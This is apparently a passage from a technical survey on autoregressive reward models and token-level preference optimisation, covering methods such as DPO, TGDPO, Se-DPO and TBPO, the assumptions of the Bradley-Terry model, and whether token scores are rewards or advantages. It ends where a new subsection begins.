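Averaging the ARM's token scores instead of summing them creates a difficulty during generation, because each token's contribution to the reward then depends on the final length, which isn't known yet. With a sum, the contribution is known as soon as the token is a candidate. One could skip the division and use the raw log probabilities, but then the scores would be combined differently during generation than in training.

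The bias in the sum also matters less in generation than in ranking finished responses. A program that guides generation token by token compares candidates at the same position and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so lowering every candidate's score by one point has no effect. Response length depends on the end marker's score relative to those of the other candidates.

Results for averaging are mixed too. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested averaging in a variant of DPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raising β from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate fell from 58.3% to 55.7%, but the win rate corrected for answer length rose from 60.8% to 62.0%. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, the win rate fell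 from 52.1% to 44.6%. They tentatively suggest that the averaged loss rewards quality per token, while the original objective concerns total quality.

### Weighting tokens unequally

A sum and an average both give every token in a response equal weight. Several methods let the weights differ, on the grounds that one wrong fact can decide a comparison while filler words rarely do. They start from the DPO loss and use the margin

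Σ_t c_w,t · β · ℓ_w,t − Σ_t c_l,t · β · ℓ_l,t

where ℓ is the log ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) at a token and c is the token's weight. If every weight is 1, this is DPO.

These methods, like those in the next part, train the language model that writes the text, not a separate reward model. The token rewards are implicit in that model's probabilities. The benchmarks measure the quality of the generated text, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of the token scores. *GenARM* and its successors use token scores to guide a frozen model, but none of the experiments below do this.

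Unequal weights also complicate the derivation of the loss. In DPO, the constant β log Z(x) cancels because both responses share the prompt. Deriving the reward token by token gives each token its own constant, which depends on the prompt and the preceding text. Once the two responses diverge, these constants differ and may not cancel.

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its token weights from a model already trained with DPO. That model's implicit reward for a token is r̂ = β · log(π_DPO/π_ref). The token's weight is 1 + αr̂ in the preferred response and 1 − αr̂ in the rejected one, where α is a positive constant. A token that the DPO model makes more likely than the reference model does therefore gets more weight in a preferred response and less in a rejected one.

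The token constants don't cancel here, but Zhu and colleagues drop them, noting that σ is an increasing function, so for any single pair the same changes to the model raise the preference probability with or without the constants. Across a training set, however, dropping the constants changes how strongly each pair influences the model, which can change which model is best for the whole dataset. For example, if the constants would add 3 to a pair's margin of 0, dropping them raises the pair's weight in the update from 0.05 to 0.5.

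With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TGDPO won 43.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 41.7% for DPO, and 34.3% on Arena-Hard, against 30.4%. To make the training pairs, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and an existing reward model selected the best and the worst. When Zhu and colleagues trained for longer, until the loss levelled off, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 30.7% and SimPO's to 4.6%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%.

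It is unclear how much of this comes from the weights. These results use an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.01 for the earlier model. If DPO doubled a token's probability, r̂ is about 0.007, and the token's weight in a preferred response is 1.0035. As written, the formula hardly distinguishes between tokens unless the log ratios are very large.

Huang and colleagues get the weights from the starting model's attention, the numbers that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. They show the model both responses, ask which is better, and record the attention from its one-token answer to every token of each response. They do this with the responses in both orders and average the results. They then scale the weights to average 1 within each response. The first token gets a lot of attention whatever it is, so they reset its weight to 1.

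The method requires two extra passes per pair and no extra training. The weights are very uneven, with the heaviest token in a response having about 30 times the average weight. The tokens with the most weight include "Yes", "No", "True", "False" and the first part of "doesn't". These could well decide a comparison, but attention only shows which tokens the model attended to, and Huang and colleagues explicitly avoid assuming that it explains the verdict.

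The paper's derivation applies the weights to the reward of the whole response, so the constant depends only on the prompt and cancels. But the derivation assumes one reward per response, while a token's weight depends on the other response in the pair, so the same response can have different rewards in different comparisons. The formula also doesn't give the exact optimum of the weighted objective. The paper's theorem limits how far the formula's solution can be from that optimum, but with responses of about 350 tokens and weights as high as 30, as in the experiments, the limit exceeds the largest possible distance and so guarantees nothing, unless the trained model is almost identical to the reference.

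The experimental results are more encouraging, though mixed. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attention weights had a raw win rate of 58.3% on AlpacaEval 2, against 44.7% for DPO, but DPO did slightly better on Arena-Hard, with 54.0% against 52.1%. With a less extensively trained version of the model, attention weights led on Arena-Hard, with 49.7% against 38.5%, while DPO did slightly better on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score.

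Weights from a fixed model can become outdated. Zhao and colleagues tracked the tokens with the largest implicit rewards during DPO training and found only 56% overlap between early and late stages. *Se-DPO* therefore recomputes the weights at every step. A small network calculates each weight from the size of the token's current implicit reward and the reference model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. High entropy tends to make the log ratio noisy. The network learns together with the language model, and the weights in each response average 1.

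*Se-DPO* acknowledges in a footnote that the token constants don't cancel and calls the loss an approximation. The derivation also inverts the token weight. Each token has its own penalty β_t for departing from the reference, and the resulting weight should be β_t/β, but the paper defines it as β/β_t. Following that definition, Zhao and colleagues describe a high weight as permission to move further from the reference. Huang and colleagues describe it as a stricter penalty, which the algebra supports. The training program uses the weights directly, so the inversion doesn't affect the results.

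On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with one reward model choosing the pairs, *Se-DPO* raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 36.2% to 43.3%. When the weights stayed fixed after an initial phase, the win rates were 41.2% and 38.3%, which supports updating them. However, the score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. The gain also depends on when the weights start to apply. With a 3-billion-parameter model, DPO's Arena-Hard win rate was 23.2%, while *Se-DPO* reached 28.8% when the weights started after 4% of training, 22.8% when they started after 20%, and 22.1% when they applied from the beginning.

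Other sources of weights in the survey by Zhao and colleagues include pairs of contrasting language models, learned masks that switch tokens on or off, and models prompted to assess their own output.

If an ARM used any of these weights to compute a response's reward as a weighted sum of token scores, guidance would need the weight of every candidate token. Attention weights require two finished responses, and the TGDPO formula requires knowing which response won. Neither is available during generation, so a developer would have to use the unweighted token scores, which would not add up to the reward used in training.

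### Comparing partial responses

The methods so far compare two complete responses, whatever weights they use. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, instead apply the Bradley–Terry model at every step and multiply the results:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = Π_i σ(β · ℓ_w,i − β · ℓ_l,i)

The loss is −Σ_i log σ(β · ℓ_w,i − β · ℓ_l,i). DPO uses the same terms but sums them before applying the logistic function.

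The earlier three-token example shows the effect. The preferred response has token scores of −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3, and the rejected one has −0.7, −0.9 and −0.8. These are log probabilities, as in an ARM, but the arithmetic is the same for other scores. With a scale of 0.5, the scaled differences at the three steps are −0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. These give probabilities of 0.463, 0.550 and 0.562, whose product is 0.143. The response-level model gave the same label a probability of 0.574.

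For the opposite label, the product is 0.106. The two possible labels have a combined probability of 0.249, although one of them must occur. The missing 0.751 belongs to mixed outcomes, in which each response wins at some steps, and these never appear in a dataset with one label per pair. Dividing 0.143 by 0.249 gives 0.574 again, because rescaling the step-by-step likelihood so that the two labels add up to one always gives the response-level Bradley–Terry model. As a model of how people label pairs, the product is not a proper distribution over the two labels, so it is better understood as a different training loss.

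This loss gives each step its own weight in the gradient, β(1 − σ(β · ℓ_w,i − β · ℓ_l,i)), whereas DPO gives all tokens in a pair the same weight. In the example, the weights are 0.269, 0.225 and 0.219. The correction is largest at the step where ℓ_w,i − ℓ_l,i is smallest, which is where the model fits the label worst.

This helps only if the preferred response gains more reward than its rival at every step. The step scores add up to the total reward, so each one measures what a token contributes, not how good the text is so far. A response can therefore be ahead throughout and still fail this condition, for example if it has an excellent first sentence and then continues only as well as the other one.

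Mathematical solutions are a counterexample. Suppose the rejected solution is correct until an error in the last line, and the preferred one starts awkwardly but ends with the right answer. The step-by-step loss lowers the probability of all the correct early steps in the rejected solution. It treats each position separately, so a large difference at the end doesn't weaken the updates to earlier steps. DPO also lowers these probabilities, but all tokens share one weight, which shrinks once the last line clearly separates the two responses, and this weakens the updates to every token.

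The pairing of positions is also arbitrary. In "The capital is Paris" and "It is Lyon", the second step compares "capital" with "is". When responses differ in length, Oi and colleagues divide both into the same number of parts, so two tokens of a 40-token response may be compared with one token of a 20-token response.

No dataset in the paper has labels for partial responses that could test the assumption, and Oi and colleagues call it unrealistic to ask users for such judgements. The nearest evidence is Nikulkov's finding that a suitably trained reward model can usually pick the better response from the first halves alone. That is much weaker than showing that the better response scores higher at every token.

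Still, the loss improved on DPO in experiments. Oi and colleagues trained four language models on school-level mathematics problems (GSM8K), dividing each response into 256 parts. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 64.4% with DPO to 68.1% for Llama-3-8B, and by 1.1 to 2.2 points for the other three models. On 500 competition problems, the gains were 1.4 to 3.0 points, or 7 to 15 problems. Very coarse divisions gave little or no benefit, and with two parts, two of the four models did slightly worse than DPO on GSM8K. The loss also raised the probability of preferred responses while lowering that of rejected ones, whereas under DPO both can fall.

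Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, describe a related method, TBPO, that deals explicitly with the different contexts. Write s_w,t and s_l,t for the prompt plus the tokens before step t in each response. The likelihood at one step is

P_t = σ(S(s_w,t, y_w,t) − S(s_l,t, y_l,t))

and the likelihood that the preferred response is ahead up to step t is the product P₁ · P₂ · … · P_t. In one version, the score S is the total reward to expect if the reference model completes the response after this token. In terms of probabilities, the difference in scores is then

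β · ℓ_w,t − β · ℓ_l,t + β · log Z(s_w,t) − β · log Z(s_l,t)

The last two terms are the constants that TGDPO and *Se-DPO* leave out. TBPO keeps them and trains a small extra network to estimate log Z. If the preferred response is already ahead before step t, these terms account for part of its lead, so the new token gets less credit. A second version scores a token by how much it improves on the average continuation. This replaces the constants with divergences that the training program can estimate from the two models.

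The first version assumes that the preferred response has better prospects at every step, which is plausible for many pairs once the two responses have diverged. The second assumes that each token of the preferred response is a greater improvement than the corresponding token of the other response, which is as strong an assumption as the one in Autoregressive DPO.

Nguyen and colleagues call the method a surrogate derived from labels on whole responses and deny that it treats the label as a fact about every token. They also argue that the correction prevents the model from attributing the whole preference to one step. The correction adjusts for unequal starting positions, but it can't identify a case where the rejected response was better at step 10, because the training data don't contain that information. The loss still favours the preferred response there. The theorem that training finds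 the best generator also assumes that the token-level preference model is true.

Another weakness is that TBPO averages the loss over the length of the shorter response. If one response has 40 tokens and the other 20, the loss excludes the last 20 tokens of the longer one, even if they contain the mistake or the correct answer that decided the comparison.

On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3 8B averaged 70.5% when trained with TBPO, 66.2% with DPO and 67.9% with the best competing token-level method. Mistral 7B averaged 61.0% with TBPO, 59.3% with DPO and 59.7% with the best competing token-level method. The two versions of TBPO scored within 0.3 points of each other on both models. On 200 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, TBPO also had the highest length-corrected win rates while writing shorter answers than its competitors.

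### How the reported gains compare

Four of these methods have results for the same starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the same benchmark, with the same reward model (PairRM) choosing the training pairs. The table shows raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Before training | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGDPO (Zhu and colleagues) | 30.6% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| *Se-DPO* (Zhao and colleagues) | 30.6% | 41.7% | 47.2% |
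| Attention weights (Huang and colleagues) | 32.6% | 44.7% | 58.3% |
| Autoregressive DPO (Oi and colleagues) | 25.3% | 37.9% | 41.1% |

The untrained model should score the same in every row, but its score ranges from 25.3% to 32.6%, and DPO's ranges from 37.9% to 44.7%. Differences in set-up, such as the choice of judge, therefore affect the scores about as much as most of the methods do. Only the gain from attention weights, 13.6 points, is clearly larger than this spread. The first two rows agree because *Se-DPO* reports exactly the same baseline figures as *TGDPO*, here and in the three other settings both papers share. Zhao and colleagues presumably copied them, in which case their gain over DPO could include differences in training or evaluation as well as the effect of the weights.

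## What the loss assumes about the reward

ARM training maximises the likelihood of the labels, which is a product with one factor for each preference pair. Each factor depends only on the difference between two summed token scores. This form implies that every response has a single reward, that only differences between rewards affect a choice, that preferences are transitive, that labels are independent, and that the reward of a response is a sum over its tokens. Real choices can violate the first four assumptions. Summing over tokens does not restrict the rewards the model can give to complete responses, but it does not establish what a single token's score means.

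### A single reward for each response

A single reward links the outcomes of different comparisons. If judges choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both reward gaps are 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that judges will choose A over C 88% of the time. A dataset with two responses for each prompt can't test this prediction because it never contains all three comparisons.

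Transitivity can fail even when every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards reproduces these choices, because the reward gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. The loss is lowest, at log 2 ≈ 0.693 per label, when all three rewards are equal. A model that predicted the true frequencies would reach 0.637.

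A single reward also hides disagreement. If half the judges strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, the two responses get equal rewards, just as they would if every judge were indifferent. Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness help when judges disagree because they have different qualities in mind, but not when they disagree about what is harmful.

Two excellent answers can have the same reward gap as two terrible ones, so preference labels can't show whether a response is good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to set a reward threshold for acceptable responses.

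The Bradley–Terry model also has no term for how similar the two responses are. Suppose 95% of judges prefer an essay to a copy of it with one typo, which implies a reward gap of 2.9. Suppose also that judges split evenly between the clean essay and a completely different one. The model then predicts that the different essay will beat the copy with the typo 95% of the time, although one typo would hardly sway most judges choosing between two unlike essays. Training on minimally edited pairs, such as those Claude-2 produced for Xu, Qiu and colleagues, may therefore give small faults too much weight.

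### Independent labels

Multiplying the label probabilities treats each label as a separate piece of evidence, which is clearly wrong when the pairs come from a ranking. Four ranked responses yield six pairs with 64 possible combinations of labels, but only 24 of these correspond to a ranking. The loss also gives a prompt with four responses six times the weight of a prompt with two.

With unlimited data, the correct rewards still minimise the average loss even if the labels depend on one another, as long as each label on its own follows the Bradley–Terry model. But a dataset of dependent labels contains less information than its size suggests. For example, if one annotator who prefers long answers labels 500 pairs, the same personal preference influences the whole set.

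Overlapping pairs can still be useful. In robot-control experiments, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) kept the number of recorded movements fixed and increased the number of comparisons among them, which improved performance in five of six tasks. However, a trained controller supplied the labels, so they lacked the habits that a human annotator's labels would share.

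### Replacing the single reward with a distribution

The Bradley–Terry model can equivalently be described using random scores. Each time a judge looks at a response, the response's score is its reward plus random noise, and the response with the higher score wins. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and a response with reward r beats one with reward r′ with probability σ(r − r′).

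*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* generalises this by letting the model learn the whole distribution of scores for each response. The scores are whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the probability of the recorded label is

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = Σ_s p(s | x, y_w) · Σ_{s′<s} p(s′ | x, y_l)

The program gives a language model the prompt and response, reads the next-token probabilities of "1" to "9", and rescales them to sum to one.

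This model can represent choices that no single reward can. Suppose A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, each with probability one third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. The model can also represent a response that divides opinion, by assigning probability to both low and high scores.

But the model still draws the two scores independently, so it doesn't solve the problem of the essay with a typo. The formula also leaves out ties. If both responses are certain to score 7, each has probability zero of winning, although one must be labelled the winner. To get a usable reward, the program takes the average score, which is 5 for A, B and C, so the cycle disappears.

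The practical gain from the new loss was small. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry loss instead lowered results by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model and role-play data, the new loss raised the accuracy of choosing between two responses from 70.4% to 71.3%. The shape of the Bradley–Terry curve therefore doesn't seem to be a major source of error in these tests. The method scores complete responses, so it can't directly replace an ARM.

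### Every reward has one log-probability form

The ARM's reward is a log probability, so it can never be positive, and its exponentials must sum to one over all responses. *GenARM* (Xu et al.) proves that these constraints exclude nothing that could be learned from preference labels.

They call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

r₁(x, y) − r₂(x, y) = f(x)

The probability of each label is the same under any two equivalent rewards, and so is the target distribution. The theorem states that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form log π(y | x), where π is a probability distribution over responses.

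To show that there is at least one, take any reward r and define

r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) − log Σ_z exp(r(x, z))

The normalized reward is r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) − log Σ_z exp r(x, z), where x is the prompt, y is a response, and the sum runs over all responses z. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so r̂ is equivalent to r. For each prompt, the exponentials of r̂ sum to one over all responses, so r̂(x, y) is the log probability of y given x.

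Each equivalence class contains at most one reward of the form log π. Suppose log π₁ and log π₂ are equivalent, so that π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) · exp(f(x)) for some function f. Summing both sides over all responses y gives 1 = exp(f(x)), so f(x) = 0 and π₁ = π₂.

Xu and colleagues extend the proof to rewards of the form β_r · log π(y | x), the form used in the ARM loss, for any positive β_r. The log probability of a response is always the sum of its token log probabilities, so assuming that rewards add up over tokens doesn't restrict the rewards of complete responses either.

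A suitable distribution exists by the theorem, but training may not find it. For example, suppose a prompt has four possible responses, aa, ab, ba and bb, and the labels compare only aa with ab and ba with bb. The first token's contribution cancels in both comparisons, so the loss is the same whether the model gives the first token a probability of 0.01 or 0.99, however many labels there are. Learning about the first token requires comparisons between responses that start differently.

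Hejna and colleagues write each comparison as a row of a matrix, with one column for every possible choice in every possible situation. Real datasets have far fewer rows than columns, so many sets of log probabilities fit the labels equally well, and some give high probability to choices that never occur in the data.

The remedy is to multiply the rejected side's summed log probability by a number λ between 0 and 1. Raising the log probability of both sides by the same amount then lowers the loss, so among solutions that fit the labels equally well, the loss is lower for those that give the recorded behaviour more probability.

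### Is the normalising sum finite?

The proof divides by Σ_z exp(r(x, z)) but doesn't show that this sum is finite. The sum is finite if responses have a length limit, because there are then only finitely many of them. Without a limit, it can be infinite. For example, if every response has a reward of zero, each of the infinitely many responses adds 1 to the sum. The corresponding log-probability reward would have to come from a uniform distribution over infinitely many responses, which doesn't exist.

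The sum is finite only if rewards fall fast enough with length to offset the growing number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of possible responses by 32,000. If the reward depends only on length, it must fall by more than log 32,000 ≈ 10.4 per token.

Generation programs always have a length limit, so the theorem holds in practice, but the sum can still give nonsense most of the probability. There are about e^1037 strings of 100 tokens, and nearly all are nonsense. Suppose judges choose nonsense over a good answer once in a million comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 13.8. With β_r = 0.05, the exact solution makes a good answer e^276 times as probable as a given nonsense string. Nonsense as a whole would still be at least e^761 times as probable as any one good answer, and there are unlikely to be nearly enough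 good answers to make up the difference.

An ARM that fitted such judges perfectly would therefore produce almost nothing but nonsense if used alone to generate text. Actual ARMs don't do this because they start as pretrained language models and their training pairs contain little nonsense. Their sensible token scores depend heavily on that pretraining, which is not part of the theorem.

DPO's reference model removes the problem by weighting each term, so the corresponding sum is Σ_z π_ref(z | x) · exp(r(x, z)/β). The reference probabilities add up to one, so the sum is finite whenever rewards have an upper limit. Nonsense contributes very little because a good reference model gives it a tiny probability.

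### What a token score means

Suppose an ARM has reached the exact solution. Its token scores then follow from the rewards of complete responses. To keep the formulas short, take β_r = 1 and define the value of a prefix, the prompt plus the tokens so far, as

V(prefix) = log Σ exp(r(x, y)), summed over all complete responses y that begin with the prefix

The ARM's probabilities for complete responses are proportional to exp(r), so the probability of the next token is exp(V) for the longer prefix divided by exp(V) for the shorter one. Its logarithm is the token score:

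log π(token | prefix) = V(prefix with the token) − V(prefix)

A token's score is the change in value it brings. The scores in a response add up to r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is the value of the prompt alone and is the same for every response to that prompt.

The four two-token responses from earlier have rewards r(aa) = 2, r(ab) = 0, r(ba) = 1 and r(bb) = 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 2.72, which sum to 13.83. Responses that begin with *a* contribute 8.39 and those that begin with *b* contribute 5.44, so the ARM gives *a* a probability of 0.61 as the first token and *b* a probability of 0.39. Both first tokens lead to an average reward of 1, but the exponential gives more weight to the high-reward response *aa* than to the low-reward response *ab*.

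This preference for a depends on the training scale β_r, which divides each reward in the formula. The probability of a is 0.79 with β_r = 0.5, nearly 1 with β_r = 0.05, and close to 0.5 with a large β_r. With a small β_r, an opening's score is therefore close to one based on its best possible continuation.

The number of continuations also affects an opening's probability. If the number of responses that begin with b and have a reward of 1 rose from two to four, b would become the more probable opening, at 0.56, though none of its continuations would be better than before.

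Equally good alternatives also have to share probability, so a low token score doesn't necessarily mean the token is bad. After b, both second tokens lead to the same reward, so each scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. After a, the better second token scores −0.13. If ten synonyms would serve equally well at some point in a sentence and nothing else would, each scores −2.3, while a word with no good alternative can score close to zero.

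Other token scores fit the labels just as well. The table compares the ARM's scores with an alternative that gives both first tokens the same score. Both sets of scores have the same totals, apart from rounding.

| Response | ARM, first token | ARM, second token | Alternative, first token | Alternative, second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | −0.50 | −0.13 | −1.63 | 1.00 | −0.63 |
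| ab | −0.50 | −2.13 | −1.63 | −1.00 | −2.63 |
| ba | −0.93 | −0.69 | −1.63 | 0.00 | −1.63 |
| bb | −0.93 | −0.69 | −1.63 | 0.00 | −1.63 |

Labels on complete responses depend only on the totals, so no number of them could distinguish between the two sets of scores. A value layer could learn either. An ARM can learn only its own, because probabilities must sum to one at each position. Yet the two would guide generation differently, since the alternative is neutral about the first token and the ARM favours a. (Which is better also depends on how the base model would continue, a source of error when sampling token by token.)

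### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

So far the loss has assumed that the label reflects the total reward of each response. Reinforcement learning researchers call the sum of rewards over a piece of behaviour its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge behaviour by its regret, which is how far it departs from the best available behaviour.

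In reinforcement learning, a state s is the current situation, and an action a is a choice made in it. The optimal value V\*(s) is the total future reward an optimal agent can expect from s. Q\*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes a and then acts optimally. The advantage A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

For two pieces of behaviour, 1 and 2, the competing models are

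- partial return: P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(Σ_t r(1, t) − Σ_t r(2, t))
- regret: P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(Σ_t A\*(1, t) − Σ_t A\*(2, t))

where r(1, t) and A\*(1, t) are the reward and advantage at step t of the first piece. Regret is the sum of the advantages with its sign reversed.

Suppose a vehicle loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

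Knox and colleagues tested both models on human preferences. They taught participants a delivery game on a grid, where driving on roads cost money, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50 dollars. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss on held-out labels was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, choices still correlated with how much each clip had improved or worsened the vehicle's prospects.

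The regret model predicted these choices better, but the experiment differed greatly from text annotation. Participants knew the rewards in advance and watched fragments of a game, whereas annotators of preference pairs usually read finished answers.

Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels from it are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal behaviour as the true reward. They proved that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model can fail to be in three circumstances.

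Likelihood training on preference data can fail when judges never make random errors. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning w or losing 10. The risky action is better if w is 11 but not if w is 9. A judge who always picks the higher reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the labels are the same and can't be used to tell which action is better. Random errors would help, because their frequency depends on the size of the reward gap.

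The partial return model can also fail when tasks vary in length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step may make an agent avoid finishing, but the constant cancels out when judges compare clips of equal length. If each clip has only one step, the labels also contain no information about the discount factor, which determines how much less a later reward counts.

A constant c added to every token's reward cancels out when the two clips being compared have equal length. This is less of a problem for preference pairs, because complete responses usually differ in length. The constant then changes the margin by c times the difference in length, so the labels can provide information about c.

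For complete responses to one prompt, the two models predict the same labels. Knox and colleagues note that this happens when both pieces of behaviour start in the same state and run to the end, and each action has only one possible outcome. Regret is then V\*(start) minus the total reward, and V\*(start) cancels because both responses start from the same prompt. The experiment therefore gives no reason to change the ARM loss for such pairs. It is still disputed whether to read the resulting token scores as rewards or as advantages.

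### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if preference labels reflect regret but the developer assumes they reflect partial return. Both formulas apply a logistic function to a difference between sums, so training produces an estimate of the advantage, which the developer takes to be a reward.

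Mistaking the advantage for a reward is harmless if the estimate is exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so an agent that collects advantages as rewards gets at most zero in total, which it reaches by always taking an optimal action. Reinforcement learning therefore finds the right behaviour, but it is unnecessary because choosing the action with the highest score gives the same result.

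Errors in the estimate can do harm. If an agent can return to an earlier state with a positive total score, it gains by repeating that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to finish as soon as possible. In 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, treating the estimate as a reward changed performance in 75, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those.

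Text has no loops, since every token makes it longer, but the ARM's scores can still create an incentive to stop early. The scores are never positive, so a reinforcement learning program that maximised their sum would tend to avoid extra tokens. An entropy bonus fixes this by adding −log π for each token the trained model chooses. When that model's probabilities match the ARM's, the bonus exactly cancels the token score.

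Knox and colleagues apply their argument to chatbots, treating a whole reply as the action and including the user's answer in the next state. A clarifying question might have little immediate value and still be the best reply. If judges favour it for that reason, the learned score is an advantage defined over turns of dialogue. They don't analyse the scores of individual tokens.

Hejna and colleagues provide the connection to ARMs. In reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of weight α, the optimal agent acts with some randomness, and its probabilities satisfy

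A\*(s, a) = α · log π\*(a | s)

Putting this into the regret model gives their method, Contrastive Preference Learning, with the loss

−log σ(α · Σ_t log π_θ(preferred action at t) − α · Σ_t log π_θ(rejected action at t))

This loss is the ARM loss when the actions are tokens, there is no discounting, and α = β_r. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret an ARM's token score as an advantage, which measures how good the token is, including its effect on the rest of the response. This interpretation agrees with the value-difference formula.

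Contrastive Preference Learning recovers the optimal behaviour if it has unlimited labels generated by the regret model. With any amount of data, the log probabilities it learns are also the correct advantages for some reward function. This second guarantee is weak because any language model is optimal for some reward, such as its own log probabilities.

The experiments don't settle what people's labels reflect. In the main robot tests, the researchers generated the labels from estimated regret, so the method's assumption about them was approximately true by design. They also tried 100 or 500 human labels on each of four simulated walking and hopping tasks. The method scored 109.1 on one hopping task, against 88.6 for a method that learns a reward first, but 48.3 against 71.6 on one walking task. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels fit the regret model poorly because one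 person produced them by following rules planned in advance.

### Reading a DPO model as a Q-function

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a similar interpretation of DPO. They treat writing as a sequence of decisions in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. A language model chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of its logits. An optimal agent with an entropy bonus chooses actions in the same way, with Q\*/β in place of the logits:

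π\*(token | prefix) = exp((Q\*(prefix, token) − V\*(prefix))/β)

One can therefore read the logits, multiplied by β, as estimates of total future reward (Q-values). Adding the same number to every logit changes the Q-values but not the probabilities, so the probabilities determine only the advantage, Q\* − V\*.

In DPO, Q\* also includes the penalty for departing from the reference model. Rearranging the equations gives the meaning of DPO's token score:

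β · log(π\*(token | prefix)/π_ref(token | prefix)) = r(prefix, token) + V\*(prefix with the token) − V\*(prefix)

The log ratio is the token's own reward, r, plus the change in value, or expected future reward. If the whole reward arrives at the last token, r is zero until then, so every earlier score is only a change in value, as in an ARM.

Adding a difference of this kind to a reward is called potential-based shaping. For any function Φ of the prefix, the shaped reward is

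r′(prefix, token) = r(prefix, token) + Φ(prefix with the token) − Φ(prefix)

Over a complete response, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving only those at the start and the end. If Φ is zero for every finished response, the total changes by −Φ(x), which is the same for both responses in a pair, so r′ and r fit the labels equally well. In the table of two-token responses, the alternative scores are the ARM's scores shaped with Φ(a) = −1.13, Φ(b) = −0.69 and Φ = 0 for the prompt and for finished responses.

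Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO's log ratio can represent every class of token rewards that differ only by shaping. As they recount, Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. That result applies to agents that take all future reward into account. Guided generation uses only the next token's score, so shaping can change the output.

Shaping subtracts Φ(prefix) from both Q\* and V\*, so it leaves advantages unchanged. Every way of dividing a response's reward among its tokens therefore gives the same advantages, and with the entropy bonus, these are the ARM's token scores. So the ARM's scores are not an arbitrary choice, even though the labels can't identify the token rewards behind them.

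If log probabilities include future reward, searching for a more probable text should find a better one. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that DPO had trained to summarise Reddit posts. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. On 256 prompts, keeping five instead of one raised the win rate against the preferred summaries in the test data by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which the researchers regard as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

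The evidence that token scores match human judgements consists of a few examples. Rafailov and colleagues altered a summary about a job offer, changing a salary of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The DPO scores singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. Xu and colleagues compared one harmless and one harmful answer about dealing with people who disagree with you, and their ARM scored "respect" and "kind" higher than "ignore" and "cruel". A stronger test would ask people to mark the words that decided their choice in many pairs, then compare the marks with the scores. It would need to allow for words that score low because there are equally good alternatives.

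## How well log-probability rewards generalise to new text

A reward model has to score text that its preference pairs don't contain. An ARM that fits its training pairs may still rank new responses wrongly. Even if it ranks them correctly, it may score individual tokens wrongly. Most of the evidence on how well it ranks new responses comes from DPO's log ratio, which is closely related to the ARM's reward.

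### Two rewards from the same language model

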